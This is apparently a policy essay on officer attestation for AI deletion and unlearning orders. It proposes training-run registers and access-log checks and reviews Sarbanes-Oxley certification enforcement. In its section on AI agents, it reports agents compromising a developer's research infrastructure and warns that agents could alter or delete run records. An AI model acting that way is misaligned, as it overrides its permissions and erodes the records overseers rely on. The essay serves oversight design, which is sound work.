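An engineer can list a model's files, erase them and testify to having done so, and the officer can ask to see the record, but finding every copy is harder. A fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, will locate exact duplicates on the company's storage, but even one more training step changes it. So the officer still needs to know which later models started from the deleted one. The definition in Everalbum's order also leaves unclear whether it covers a new model that learned from the deleted model's answers without being trained on the photos. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the company had developed that model "in part"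 using the photos.

With unlearning, the model files remain, and the officer has to certify that they no longer contain the removed information. No agreed test exists for this, because neither a model's answers nor its parameters can show conclusively that the information is gone. An officer accused of lying could point to a test that the model passed. Proving that someone knew a file still existed is much easier than proving they knew a removal was incomplete.

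The developer's incentives also differ between deletion and unlearning. A company that secretly keeps a model it was supposed to delete takes a risk each time it uses it, while one that unlearns only superficially can keep selling the model openly. It may also have a better product, because thorough unlearning can damage the model's other abilities.

It therefore makes more sense for an officer to attest to the work than to the result. "The hazardous knowledge is gone" is a scientific judgment that may be wrong. An officer can more safely sign a statement that the company carried out the 15 listed runs, that the model then answered 4% of the test questions, and that it answered 35% after a day of fine-tuning. The regulator can decide whether that is good enough. But the list of runs then matters far more than it would for a deletion.

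Suppose the regulator in the hypothetical case had ordered the developer to destroy the model instead. Run A, the failed removal attempt, would hardly matter once its saved copies were deleted. Run B, the later fine-tuning job, would matter because it produced another version to delete, and run C would matter because the contractor might still have a copy. But if the model stays in use, the regulator needs to know about all three runs.

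Deletion is also complete once every copy is gone, whereas a claim that a model has unlearned something can become false as soon as someone fine-tunes the model again.

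## Could the officer know that the list of runs is complete?

An officer who attests that a list of training runs is complete relies on records the company keeps for other reasons, such as allocating processors, comparing results and paying bills. Any of those records can miss a run. But a removal order usually concerns one model, and tracing what happened to one model is much easier than accounting for everything a company has trained.

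### How many runs are there?

No developer appears to publish a current count of its training runs, but slightly older figures show the scale. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 778,135 language-model training jobs at the Chinese technology company over three months, or about 8,500 a day. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's two research clusters handled 4 million jobs of all kinds in 11 months.

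A job, which is the work an engineer submits to the scheduler (the software that assigns processors), doesn't always correspond to one run. Meta's scheduler limited each job to seven days, so a longer run needed several jobs. A job stopped by a hardware fault could restart under its old number, and one large job did so 35 times. At ByteDance, restarts split ten days of one model's training into 28 separate stretches. Engineers there also restarted jobs 9,582 times in three months to change the code or the data. A regulator would care about those restarts, because the data can change partway through what looks like a single run.

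Most jobs are small. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) studied a Japanese cluster of 800 processors while a single medical language-model project was using it. Jobs that fitted on one eight-processor server made up 76.9% of the total but took 1.8% of the processor time. Small jobs can matter most after knowledge has been removed from a model. In a speed test on the same cluster, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model took 28 minutes on one server, and a job of that size may be enough to bring the removed knowledge back.

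### What each record misses

The scheduler's log records each job's user, start time, number of processors and name. Engineers choose the names, so a fine-tuning job can be called "eval_test_3" and look like a test. An engineer who reserves a server for a day can also do five training runs inside one job. The log doesn't cover machines outside the cluster.

Experiment trackers are more informative because they store each run's settings and results, which researchers use to compare runs. But a tracker records a run only if the training code sends it the data, and a researcher can switch the tracker off, delete a failed run or send the results to a personal account.

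Checkpoints, the copies of a model that the software saves during training, are physical evidence that a run took place. But Konishi and colleagues planned for jobs that write several terabytes of checkpoints every hour, and teams with that much data have good reason to delete old copies. A checkpoint can also come from work that the scheduler never listed as training. For example, an engineer can average the parameters of two saved models on an ordinary computer. If one of them still contained the hazardous knowledge, the merged model might contain some of it too.

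Cloud bills are harder for an engineer to alter because another company issues them. But a contractor may pay its own provider, and an employee may use a personal account. Some fine-tuning services charge by the amount of text, so those runs never appear on the bill as computing hours.

Reconstructing the history later is even harder. Konishi and colleagues could not calculate reliable repair times for their cluster because their incident records came from chat messages with imprecise timestamps. Those records concerned hardware faults, but an officer who asked engineers to remember last year's fine-tuning jobs would probably do no better.

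### When an AI agent starts the run

AI agents now do a large share of the work at some developers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November, agents were completing without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

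These figures suggest that researchers start fewer of their runs by hand, although they don't count training runs, and many experiments don't change a model's parameters. If an agent works through a researcher's account, the scheduler lists the agent's jobs under that researcher's name, even if the researcher didn't know about them. A team lead could then be honestly mistaken about the team's runs.

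Agents can cause this problem without being good at research, because a failed experiment that trained a model is still a training run. Owen and Bye (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as useful as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time.

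Even a detailed ledger kept by AI agents can omit a training run. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a 12-week project in which agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. Because a ledger of that kind starts from what the agents reported, it would not reveal a training run that none of them wrote up.

AI agents could also tamper with the run register. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A company should therefore keep its register where agents can add entries but can't change or delete them.

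*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) recommends that developers disclose what proportion of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews, and which uses of internal models they prohibit, such as access to processor clusters. For a model under a removal order, a narrower rule might be enough, under which no agent may start a run on it without a named person's approval.

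### Building the controls

Disclosure controls would first need to define a reportable training run. It could be any process that takes the affected model, or a copy or descendant of it, and produces a new set of parameters, whether employees, contractors or agents carry it out. This covers failed attempts, merged models and fine-tuning that adds a small set of parameters to the existing ones. The definition also needs a rule for counting runs. Restarts with the same code and data could share one entry, but a change of data would require a new one.

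In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025), 3,079 jobs that each used at least 128 processors accounted for around half the training hours on one company's cluster. A register that exempted smaller jobs would be manageable, but it would leave out the 28-minute job on eight processors.

The company then needs a run register that staff fill in when they launch a run. The scheduler would reject any job that loads the affected model without a register number. Whoever launched the job would enter their name, the starting checkpoint, the data and the purpose, and the software would add the hours used and the resulting checkpoint. Because the entry exists before anyone knows the result, a team can't hide a failed attempt such as run A by never recording it.

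A launch check can only confirm that someone filled in the form. *When AI Writes the Number* (Sampath, 2026) describes a company whose automated system approved payments because they met every rule, although the payment data was wrong. Similarly, a scheduler would accept a fine-tuning job that an engineer had registered as an evaluation.

For each checkpoint, the company would also record its fingerprint, the run that produced it and its parent checkpoint, or both parents if it was a merged model. Staff could then trace every checkpoint in service back to the original. If a checkpoint's fingerprint doesn't match the output of any registered run, a run is missing from the list.

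This would reveal run B, the fine-tuning job that restored some of the knowledge, if the resulting model was in service or still in storage, but not if someone had deleted it. Even then, the storage system's access log would show that a job had loaded the model it started from, because a job has to read a model's parameters before it can change them.

### A month of processor-hours

Reconciliation means comparing the register with an independent record of computing use. Suppose a developer has 20,000 processors and a month has 720 hours.

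| Item | Processor-hours |
|---|---|
| Total available | 14,400,000 |
| Training runs in the register | 8,900,000 |
| Evaluations, data preparation and answering users | 4,100,000 |
| Idle time and repairs | 1,340,000 |
| Unexplained | 60,000 |

The developer has explained 99.6% of its hours, but the 28-minute fine-tuning job used only about 3.8 processor-hours, so the remainder has room for thousands like it:

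$$\frac{60{,}000}{3.8} \approx 15{,}800 \text{ runs}$$

Better accounting wouldn't solve this. The developer's totals would have to be accurate to one part in 3.8 million for one such job to stand out, and rounding the length of every job to the nearest minute could introduce a larger error than that. Comparing totals is a good way to find a missing run that took weeks on thousands of processors, but not one as small as run B.

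Matching individual jobs works better. Every job in the scheduler's log should have a register number or a label showing that it wasn't training, so staff can spot a job with neither, whatever its size. But this check would miss jobs with false labels. Suppose 100,000 jobs that month had a label such as "evaluation", and staff examined 500 at random and found all the labels correct. They could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of the labels were wrong, but that could still mean nearly 600 mislabeled jobs.

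Staff could do better by starting from the model. If the access log shows that only 900 of the 100,000 jobs loaded the affected model or one of its descendants, they can examine all 900, however small or large, instead of estimating from a sample. A developer therefore has a realistic chance of listing every run on one model on its own machines, even if it could never do so for the whole company. This works only if the access log was switched on before the runs took place.

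### Do sub-certificates inform the signer?

In finance, executives fill some of the gaps in their knowledge with sub-certificates signed by employees. Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't require them, but nearly all large companies use them. EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) reports that 92% of the 102 companies surveyed routinely had at least one employee sign one each quarter. One in four of the companies had 51 or more signers.

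A developer that copied the usual practice would probably miss both run B and run C. Among the companies, 66% included senior vice presidents as signers but only 9% included managers, so someone at the level of run B's team lead would seldom sign. Outside vendors almost never sign, which leaves out run C's contractor.

There is little evidence that executives learn much from sub-certificates. Many of the companies said the process had rarely or never identified a concern. That may mean there was little to find, or that people fixed problems before signing. One respondent said the process prompted discussions and edits to draft disclosures even though formal concerns were rare. But about a third of the companies had no formal process for vetting a concern, so nobody might follow up on a warning.

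Sub-certificates can also protect the signer or discourage other people from speaking up. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* warns that someone other than the chief executive may end up responsible, or that nobody may know who is. In an experiment reported in Lowe, Pope and Samuels (2015), *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, participants felt less responsible for reporting a superior's fraud, and were less willing to report it, when the superior had signed a sub-certificate denying any fraud. If run B's team lead signs that the list is complete, an engineer who knows otherwise may likewise decide that the error is now the lead's responsibility. The experiment measured what people said they would do, so the effect in a real company could be smaller or larger.

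Legal caution can also lead companies to keep fewer records. *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls*, from the law firm BCLP, advises companies to consider whether to document how they resolved red flags, because opponents in a lawsuit can obtain emails. This is ordinary advice, but a regulator would want those documents to exist.

Formal compliance may even make people less inclined to blame the chief executive. *The certification effect of new legislation* (2023) compared companies that had to meet all of Sarbanes-Oxley's governance requirements with companies temporarily exempt from a key one. After announcing that their accounts had been wrong, the fully covered companies became 26% less likely to replace their chief executives, while the exempt companies became 45% more likely to. This evidence concerns the whole system of requirements, not sub-certificates in particular.

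Sub-certificates for training runs still seem worth having if they require facts. A team lead can easily answer "Are you aware of any missing runs?" with a no, without checking. If the request is instead "List every job in which your team loaded this model since 1 March, with its register number", the lead has to search, and the company can check the answer against the access log. The company should send the same request to every engineer with access to the model and let them answer the certifying officer directly, so that the officer doesn't rely on the lead's signature alone. Contractors should have to answer it as a condition of getting the model.

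Timing matters more here than in finance. EY found that companies usually give employees two weeks or less to return the forms, and hundreds of half-hour fine-tuning jobs could run in two weeks. The simplest remedy is to block all training on the model from when the list closes until the officer signs. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, and an attestation could likewise lapse at the next run.

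### Is the officer certifying the unknowable?

An officer could reasonably object that none of this proves the list is complete. Someone could copy the model to a private machine and train it there without leaving any record the company can see. The officer would be guaranteeing that no unlisted training happened, even on machines the company can't search. Officers who signed anyway might treat the attestation as a formality. If the law punished incomplete lists regardless of fault, punishment would depend partly on luck.

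The usual reply is that the officer's duty is to maintain and test controls, as in the Sarbanes-Oxley clause on them. Finance chiefs certify accounts without knowing about every invoice because they have a system that catches most errors and they know how well it works. An officer certifying the list of runs can know whether the register existed, whether the access log was on, how many jobs staff examined and how many hours remain unexplained.

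That reply is persuasive about what officers can fairly be punished for, but less so about how much assurance the regulator gets. A missing $100 invoice doesn't make a large company's accounts misleading, so a system that catches most errors is good enough. But after hazardous knowledge is removed from a model, one missing run that cost less than $100 could be the one that restored it. Good controls are therefore weaker evidence that nothing important is missing from a list of runs than from a set of accounts.

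Testing can show how much weaker. The company could have someone secretly launch 20 small unregistered training jobs on the affected model and see how many the controls catch. Suppose they catch 17 of the 20, or 85%, and also turn up six genuine unregistered runs. If genuine runs are as easy to find as the planted ones, there were probably about seven:

$$\frac{6}{0.85} \approx 7$$

So roughly one run is still missing from the list. The estimate would be too low if somebody was hiding runs, because a planted job is easier to find than a concealed one. The officer could still report the result, and the regulator could decide whether an 85% detection rate was good enough or whether to test the model further. The planted jobs would also have to go on the list.

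In the hypothetical case, these controls could detect run B if it took place on the company's own cluster. The scheduler would have required a register number, the access log would have recorded the team loading the model, and the team lead would have had to give a false answer to a specific question. An officer at a company without these controls could honestly deny knowing about run B, but not claim that the company had tested its controls. An officer who had the access log switched off to avoid finding out would be close to wilful blindness.

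Run C is harder because the contractor may have used its own computers. If so, the run would not appear on the developer's bill or in its scheduler. But the contractor must have got the model from somewhere. If an employee sent it, a log of every transfer out of the company would show who received a copy, and the officer could require a signed list of runs from each recipient. If the contractor used the developer's own fine-tuning service, the run took place on machines whose records the developer controls.

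But if an employee copied the model to a drive and gave it to the contractor, the officer could carry out every check and still sign an incomplete list. The officer's statement about the controls would be true. The regulator would learn about run C only if the contractor or the employee came forward, or if someone found the retrained model in use.

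## How often have executives been punished for false certificates?

Executives have seldom been punished for false certificates, and hardly ever for the certificate alone. By 2012, ten years after Sarbanes-Oxley, US prosecutors had charged only a handful of people with certifying a company report they knew was false. The SEC has brought far more civil cases, but it usually adds the false-certificate claim to a fraud case it would have brought anyway. These low numbers could mean that executives took the threat seriously, that prosecutors punished offenders in other ways, or that most false certificates never came to light.

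### Five finance chiefs at HealthSouth

The first criminal case involved HealthSouth, an Alabama company that ran rehabilitation and surgery centres. Its finance chief, Weston Smith, certified the report for the second quarter of 2002 within weeks of Sarbanes-Oxley becoming law. The Department of Justice alleged that the report overstated the company's cash by more than $300 million and its total assets by about $1.5 billion.

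Smith left the post that August, according to the Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Weston L. Smith*. CFO magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2005) mentions speculation that Smith had realized the new law could implicate him. If so, the threat led one signer to leave but did not end the fraud, because HealthSouth's next finance chief, Malcolm McVay, signed a false report for the third quarter.

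Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy, securities fraud and false certification on 19 March 2003, seven days after the investigation into HealthSouth's finances began. The Department of Justice (2003) believed he was the first person in the country to face the certification charge. A week later William Owens, a former finance chief who had also been chief executive for about six months, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and false certification. Prosecutors charged McVay with knowingly causing a false certification, which carries up to 10 years in prison. By December the department had charged 16 people and secured 14 guilty pleas, including one from every finance chief in the company's history.

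The SEC also sued Smith and Owens. Its *William T. Owens and Weston L. Smith* (2003) accuses both of fraud but only Owens of breaking the certification rules, probably because Smith signed before the SEC's rule on section 302 certificates took effect. The criminal offence in section 906, by contrast, applied as soon as the Act became law.

Owens received five years in prison and Smith 27 months. Those sentences covered all of their offences, so it is hard to tell how much the false certificates added.

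### What the jury had to believe about Richard Scrushy

The larger target was HealthSouth's founder and former chief executive, Richard Scrushy. A grand jury indicted him in October 2003 on 85 counts, three of them under section 906. Salky and Rosman (2004), in *Is Sarbanes-Oxley Vulnerable to Constitutional Challenge?*, describe what each of the three alleged:

- Scrushy personally certified the false report for the second quarter of 2002.
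- He caused the company's next chief executive and its finance chief to certify the false report for the third quarter.
- In March 2003 he tried to get the finance chief to certify an amended version of that report, which was also false.

Only the first count concerned Scrushy's own signature. In the other two, prosecutors treated someone who arranges a false certificate as guilty of the offence too. This approach would matter for removal documentation if a chief executive told a junior officer to sign a log that both knew was incomplete.

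In a later indictment discussed by the law firm Stinson Leonard Street, the government accused someone of putting another person's name on a certificate without that person signing it. The government charged this as securities fraud and used section 906 only for a certificate that the accused had actually signed. The firm suggests that section 906 may require the wrongdoer's own signature. Another possible reason for the choice of charges is that, if the signature was forged, nobody had certified anything.

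Scrushy asked the court to dismiss the section 906 counts, arguing that the law was unconstitutionally vague. He said that "fairly presents" and "in all material respects" had no clear meaning, and that "willfully certifies" made no sense because certifying a report is an innocent act. Judge Karon Bowdre of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama rejected this in November 2004 in *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, the first ruling on the question. She noted that auditors and courts had used the disputed phrases for decades. She also pointed to a tax offence that had worked in much the same way since 1954, which punishes anyone who willfully signs a return under penalty of perjury without believing it to be true.

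The ruling also clarified what "willfully" adds to "knowingly". Prosecutors had charged Scrushy under the 20-year tier of section 906, and the judge accepted their own summary of what they would have to prove:

1. He knew that the report contained materially false information.
2. He falsely certified that it was materially accurate.
3. He knew that the law forbade such a certification.
4. He specifically intended to break the law.

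On this reading, the 10-year tier requires only the first two. But the reading comes from one trial judge who adopted a concession by the prosecution, and elsewhere in the opinion "willfully" means only that the officer signed intentionally. Another court could decide differently.

Salky and Rosman had expected the vagueness argument to fail, partly because the law doesn't force anyone to lie. An executive who knows that a report is false can hold it back until someone corrects it. The statutory fine for filing late was $100 a day, payable by the company. A removal order would need to allow a similar delay, since an officer facing a heavy penalty for lateness has a reason to sign a log that isn't ready.

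In June 2005 the jury acquitted Scrushy of all charges. Few doubted that the accounts were false, because the finance chiefs had admitted it, so the jury had to decide whether Scrushy knew. Prosecutors asked jurors to believe former colleagues who had pleaded guilty and stood to gain from cooperating. The defence said these colleagues had committed the fraud and hidden it from him.

The certificate did not help the jury decide what Scrushy knew. In The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, the lawyer Timothy Hoeffner says that if the jurors had been convinced Scrushy knew, convicting him of false certification would have been the next logical step. Another lawyer, Steven Smith, blamed the number of charges. The jurors had a 37-page verdict form covering three dozen counts. The newspaper mentions only one count under Sarbanes-Oxley, although the 2004 ruling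 had listed three.

In 2009 an Alabama judge heard a shareholders' lawsuit over the same fraud. The standard of proof was lower than in a criminal trial, and the judge found that Scrushy had known about the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

A prosecutor could have the same problem with run A, the failed removal attempt that the officer knew about. If the only evidence is testimony from an engineer who remembers telling the officer, and who left the run off the log, the defence will blame the engineer. A dated message that the officer answered would be much better evidence.

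### Criminal charges since HealthSouth

Four years after the Act passed, only a handful of cases under any part of it had reached court, according to Madigan's *SOX*, an article in the trade publication Risk. The Department of Justice's *President's Corporate Fraud Task Force Marks Five Years of Ensuring Corporate Integrity* (2007) reports charges against more than 50 people under section 1348, the Act's new securities-fraud offence. It also reports charges for false certification but gives no number, which suggests that few people were charged.

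For the Act's tenth anniversary, a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2012) again found that only "a handful" of people had faced criminal charges over certificates. The Wall Street Journal published a similar review that week under the headline "Law's Big Weapon Sits Idle". *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used to Give Sarbanes-Oxley Teeth* (2012), a law firm's blog post that draws on that review, describes the threat of prison as "totally unused". That is wrong, given the HealthSouth pleas, though it is closer to the truth for the 2008 financial crisis.

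The post repeats an explanation that David Cardona, a former FBI official, gave the Journal. In 2009 a jury acquitted two Bear Stearns hedge-fund managers in the first attempt to charge financiers with fraud related to the crisis. Afterwards officials doubted that they could persuade a jury that a crime had occurred in a complicated, technical case. A case about which fine-tuning jobs belonged in a log would be at least as technical.

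Juries sometimes convict executives of false certification. In 2017 a federal jury in New York found Brian Block, the former chief financial officer of the property company American Realty Capital Properties, guilty of two counts of false certification, along with securities fraud, conspiracy and making false filings. The judge sentenced Block to 18 months in prison for all the offenses combined.

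### The SEC's civil cases

The SEC can fine an executive or ban them from running public companies, and it doesn't have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Insurance Journal reported that the SEC had invoked the certification requirement in more than 200 civil cases by July 2012.

The pace seems to have fallen sharply since then. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) examines how the SEC enforces Rule 13a-14, which implements section 302. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also titled *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), the agency brought fewer than two dozen actions against chief executives and finance chiefs under the rule from 2020 to 2024. That is fewer than five a year, compared with about 20 a year in the earlier figure, although the two sources may have counted differently. The SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 and 583 in fiscal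 2024.

Suppose 5,000 companies file four reports a year and two officers certify each one. The officers would sign 200,000 certificates over five years, and the SEC would have challenged fewer than one in 8,000. Most of the others were presumably true, so this rate doesn't measure how likely the SEC is to challenge a false one.

Steinberg and Steinberg found only one case since 2002 in which the SEC sued an officer solely over a knowingly false certificate, and none solely over a carelessly false one. Most of the officers sued worked for very small companies, and enforcement against officers of S&P 500 companies was "nearly nonexistent".

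In one early case the certificate did seem to add something. The SEC sued the boxing promoter Cedric Kushner Promotions in 2004 and alleged that its chief executive had signed both the annual report and the certificate without reading either. *SEC Brings Another Certification Enforcement* (2004), a note on TheCorporateCounsel.net, quotes a lawyer who thought the SEC would probably have sued over the underlying conduct anyway. But the allegation shows how a certificate can help against an officer who pleads ignorance. Section 302 requires officers to certify that they have reviewed the report, so an officer who signs without reading it has made a false statement.

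Steinberg and Steinberg attribute the low number of cases to SEC policy. They argue that Rule 13a-14 covers negligence as well as deliberate lies, which would make these cases easy to win, and that the SEC has chosen not to bring them against senior people at large companies. The SEC does seem to have been timid. But the courts have not settled whether a negligently false certificate breaks the rule, and for years some judges held that even a deliberately false one did not.

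### What SEC v. Jensen decided

Rule 13a-14 requires each report to include the officers' certificates, but it does not explicitly require the certificates to be true. After the mortgage lender Countrywide nearly collapsed, the SEC accused its former chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, and its former finance chief, Eric Sieracki, of falsely certifying three annual reports. Naked Capitalism's *More on the Lack of Criminal Prosecutions* (2011) reproduces the judge's order, which followed a 2008 ruling from Illinois and held that a false certificate was not an independent violation, so the SEC would have to win on some other ground.

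The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that reading in *SEC v. Jensen* in 2016. The SEC had accused Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve, the former chief executive and finance chief of the water-treatment company Basin Water, of improperly reporting millions of dollars in revenue. A trial judge had ruled for both men without a jury. The Ninth Circuit overturned that ruling because the SEC had been entitled to a jury, and it also decided two other points needed for a new trial.

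The Ninth Circuit's first holding was that an officer breaks Rule 13a-14 by certifying a false report, and not only by failing to certify one. Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Whose “Misconduct” Triggers SOX 304 Disgorgement* explains that the court left open what the officer must have known. Judge Carlos Bea, who wrote separately, would have required at least recklessness. If other judges agree with him, the negligence cases that Steinberg and Steinberg want the SEC to bring would fail.

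The court also ruled on executive pay under Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which applies when a company has to correct its accounts "as a result of misconduct". The chief executive and finance chief must then repay any bonus or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the wrong accounts came out, along with any profit from selling the company's shares in that time. Jensen and Tekulve argued that the section applied only to their own misconduct. The court held that misconduct at the company is enough, even if neither officer took part in it.

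A drafter of an AI statute could avoid 14 years of litigation by stating outright that a false attestation is itself a violation and what the signer must have known to be liable.

### Repaying the bonus

Section 304 comes closest of any part of Sarbanes-Oxley to holding executives responsible for what they did not know, but it has been slow to have any effect. *The Unfulfilled Promise of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 304* (Fichtner, Rozycki and Heaston, 2015) notes that companies' corrections of their accounts rose from 163 in 2001 to 681 in 2006, and that the SEC brought no claims under the section in those years. Shareholders tried to sue under it instead, but the courts held that only the SEC could.

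The SEC brought its first claim under the provision in May 2007, against former officers of the software company Mercury Interactive. Later that year it recovered nearly $470 million from the former chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealth over backdated stock options. Holland & Knight (2022) describes that recovery as the provision's dramatic debut. In a more ordinary case, a jury found Carl Jasper, finance chief of the chipmaker Maxim, liable for fraud, and the court ordered him to repay $1.8 million and pay a separate $360,000 penalty.

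Fichtner and colleagues report that the SEC's commissioners split along party lines in 2010 over whether to use the provision against executives who had done nothing wrong. A former SEC enforcement official quoted in Insurance Journal's *SEC Eyes Clawbacks of Executives’ Pay in Cases of Misconduct* (2021) said "perceived unfairness" might explain why there had been so few such cases. An accounting analyst quoted in CorpWatch's *Clawbacks Without Claws*, a repost of a 2011 New York Times article, thought the provision was a deterrent only "if they use it". The SEC did use it more often for a time, according to figures from the consultancy Cornerstone Research in Mondaq's *Cornerstone Research Report Highlights Rise in SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement*.

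| Period | Use of section 304 by the SEC | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 to the end of 2006 | None | Fichtner and colleagues |
| 2007 | First claims, including nearly $470 million from one executive | Holland & Knight |
| Up to September 2011 | $12.2 million from nine executives at five companies, with other cases pending | CorpWatch |
| July 2002 to October 2021 | 15 uses against executives not accused of misconduct | Insurance Journal |
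| Fiscal year 2021 | Three actions | Mondaq |
| Fiscal year 2022 | Nine actions | Mondaq |

The $12.2 million evidently leaves out the UnitedHealth recovery, so it probably covers only the more recent cases. Since late 2023, US stock exchanges have also required listed companies to recover excess bonuses themselves after an accounting correction, whether or not anyone misbehaved.

A repayment rule is an appealing way to deal with omitted runs. If a team lead had deliberately hidden run B, the officer who signed the log could lose a year's bonus without a prosecutor having to prove what the officer knew. That would give the officer a personal reason to fund good controls, and the officer would not go to prison for a subordinate's lie.

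For removal documentation, an officer should have to repay money if the regulator finds that a run is missing, and should repay less, or nothing, if the company reports the run first. Copying the trigger from section 304 would be a mistake, because it lets an officer keep the money as long as nobody files a correction. In *SEC v. Shanahan*, which Fichtner and colleagues discuss, the judge dismissed the claim because the company had never corrected its accounts.

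### Do few cases mean that the threat is empty?

The number of criminal certification charges is the product of three quantities, and only the result is visible:

$$\text{charges} = F \times d \times p$$

The number of charges is *F* × *d* × *p*, where *F* is the number of certificates that executives sign knowing they are false, *d* is the share that investigators discover, and *p* is the share of those for which prosecutors choose the certification offence. Five charges in a decade could come from 1,000 false certificates, if investigators discovered 5% and prosecutors used section 906 in a tenth of those, or from 20 false certificates, if both shares were 50%. The first case involves fifty times as many false certificates as the second.

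There is good evidence that *p* is low. The Justice Department's 2007 fact sheet counts 1,236 corporate fraud convictions in the task force's first five years, including 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 finance chiefs. The charges it lists are mostly older ones such as securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy and obstruction, and prosecutors hardly used section 906 during those years.

This is partly because much of the misconduct behind those convictions took place before the certificates existed. WorldCom's Bernard Ebbers, for example, resigned three months before the Act became law and never signed one, though one of the lawyers in The New York Sun's article supposed that a certification charge against him would have produced one more guilty verdict.

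Prosecutors also had little to gain from the new certification charge. Akin Gump's *Department of Justice has a big new stick* (2007) suggests that they may have seen no reason to risk using section 1348, an untested law that carries up to 25 years in prison, when the older fraud offences already allowed 20, especially as the federal sentencing guidelines treated the fraud offences alike. The argument is stronger for section 906, whose maximum is only 20 years. Sarbanes-Oxley, which created the certification offence, also made it less useful by raising the maximum for mail fraud from five years to 20.

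This explanation doesn't apply well to AI. Mail and wire fraud cover schemes to take money or property, and a regulator that receives an incomplete list of runs has usually lost neither. Securities fraud would apply only if the developer had also misled investors. Prosecutors would have only section 1001, the falsified-records offence and whatever the AI statute provided, so they might use a dedicated attestation offence more than they have used section 906.

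Certificates may also serve as evidence in cases that the tallies record as fraud, because an officer who has signed cannot easily disown the accounts. This must sometimes help in settlement talks, though nobody seems to have measured how often. Their value at trial looks limited. The jury convicted Ebbers without a certificate, largely on the testimony of his former finance chief, while Scrushy was acquitted despite having signed one. A certificate proves what the officer told the regulator, but prosecutors still need a witness or a document to prove what the officer knew.

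Companies may have made that proof harder to find. Insurance Journal attributes the small number of criminal cases to a preference for familiar fraud charges and to steps corporations have taken to insulate their top executives from blame. Sub-certificates can serve that purpose. If such steps explain much of the shortage of cases, the threat of prosecution has changed how companies document decisions more than what executives do.

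The last possibility is that *F* is low because the threat works. The Justice Department's fact sheet credits section 906 with "an enormous deterrent effect on corporate crime", but it was published to celebrate the task force's anniversary and offers no data for this. Peter Henning, a law professor, told Insurance Journal that the Act had deterred accounting fraud, but he credited the longer sentences for fraud in general. HealthSouth counts against the department's claim, because three of its finance chiefs faced certification charges over reports for the first two quarters in which the law applied. But it is a single company, already deep in a fraud that would have been hard to stop without confessing. Counting prosecutions can't show whether accounts in general became more truthful.

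### What happens to managers who are caught

Prison is only one of the consequences an executive risks by signing a false certificate. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation*, followed the 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Justice Department identified as responsible in 788 enforcement actions between January 1978 and September 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, most of them explicitly fired. Many also lost money on their shares, paid SEC fines or faced limits on future employment. About 620 people (28%) faced criminal charges and penalties, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

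Most of that period came before Sarbanes-Oxley, so these managers suffered heavily without a certification offence. Section 906 may therefore add fairly little threat for an executive who expects to be caught. It matters more to one who could otherwise say the report was somebody else's work.

The 93% figure covers only people whom the authorities had already identified, so it doesn't measure how likely a dishonest manager is to be caught. Enforcement actions can also take years, and some of these people would have changed jobs in that time anyway. The agencies also probably pursued the worst cases, in which dismissal was most likely.

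An AI executive who signs a false certificate may be less likely to lose their job than one who signs false accounts. Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that managers were more likely to be forced out when the misconduct had cost shareholders more, and when the company was better governed. False accounts hurt shareholders, who can press the board to act. A hidden fine-tuning job that restores a model's hazardous knowledge may cost shareholders nothing, and might even give the company a better product to sell. The board would have much less reason to fire the officer who left it off the list, unless the regulator made the omission expensive for the company.

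## What happened when other financial regulators made named managers answerable?

New York and Britain both make named managers in financial firms answerable to regulators, in ways that differ from Sarbanes-Oxley. In New York, executives certify a technical programme every year, and can admit in the same filing that it falls short. In Britain, regulators can punish a senior manager who misleads them or fails to take reasonable steps, even if the manager signed nothing. They have rarely done this, but two of the cases involved problems that closely resemble those with a list of training runs.

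### New York's cybersecurity certificate

New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms, and will also receive developers' filings under the RAISE Act. Its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, requires each firm to run a security programme that includes risk assessments, access controls and testing. In the regulation's introduction, New York State says that "senior management must take this issue seriously", and treats the annual certificate as part of doing so.

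In the certificate, the firm states that it materially complied with the regulation during the previous calendar year. Originally, one senior officer could sign it. Since the 2023 amendments, the firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer (CISO) have both had to sign, according to the text in myctrl.tools' *500.17(b)(2)*. If the firm has no CISO, the senior officer responsible for its cybersecurity programme signs instead.

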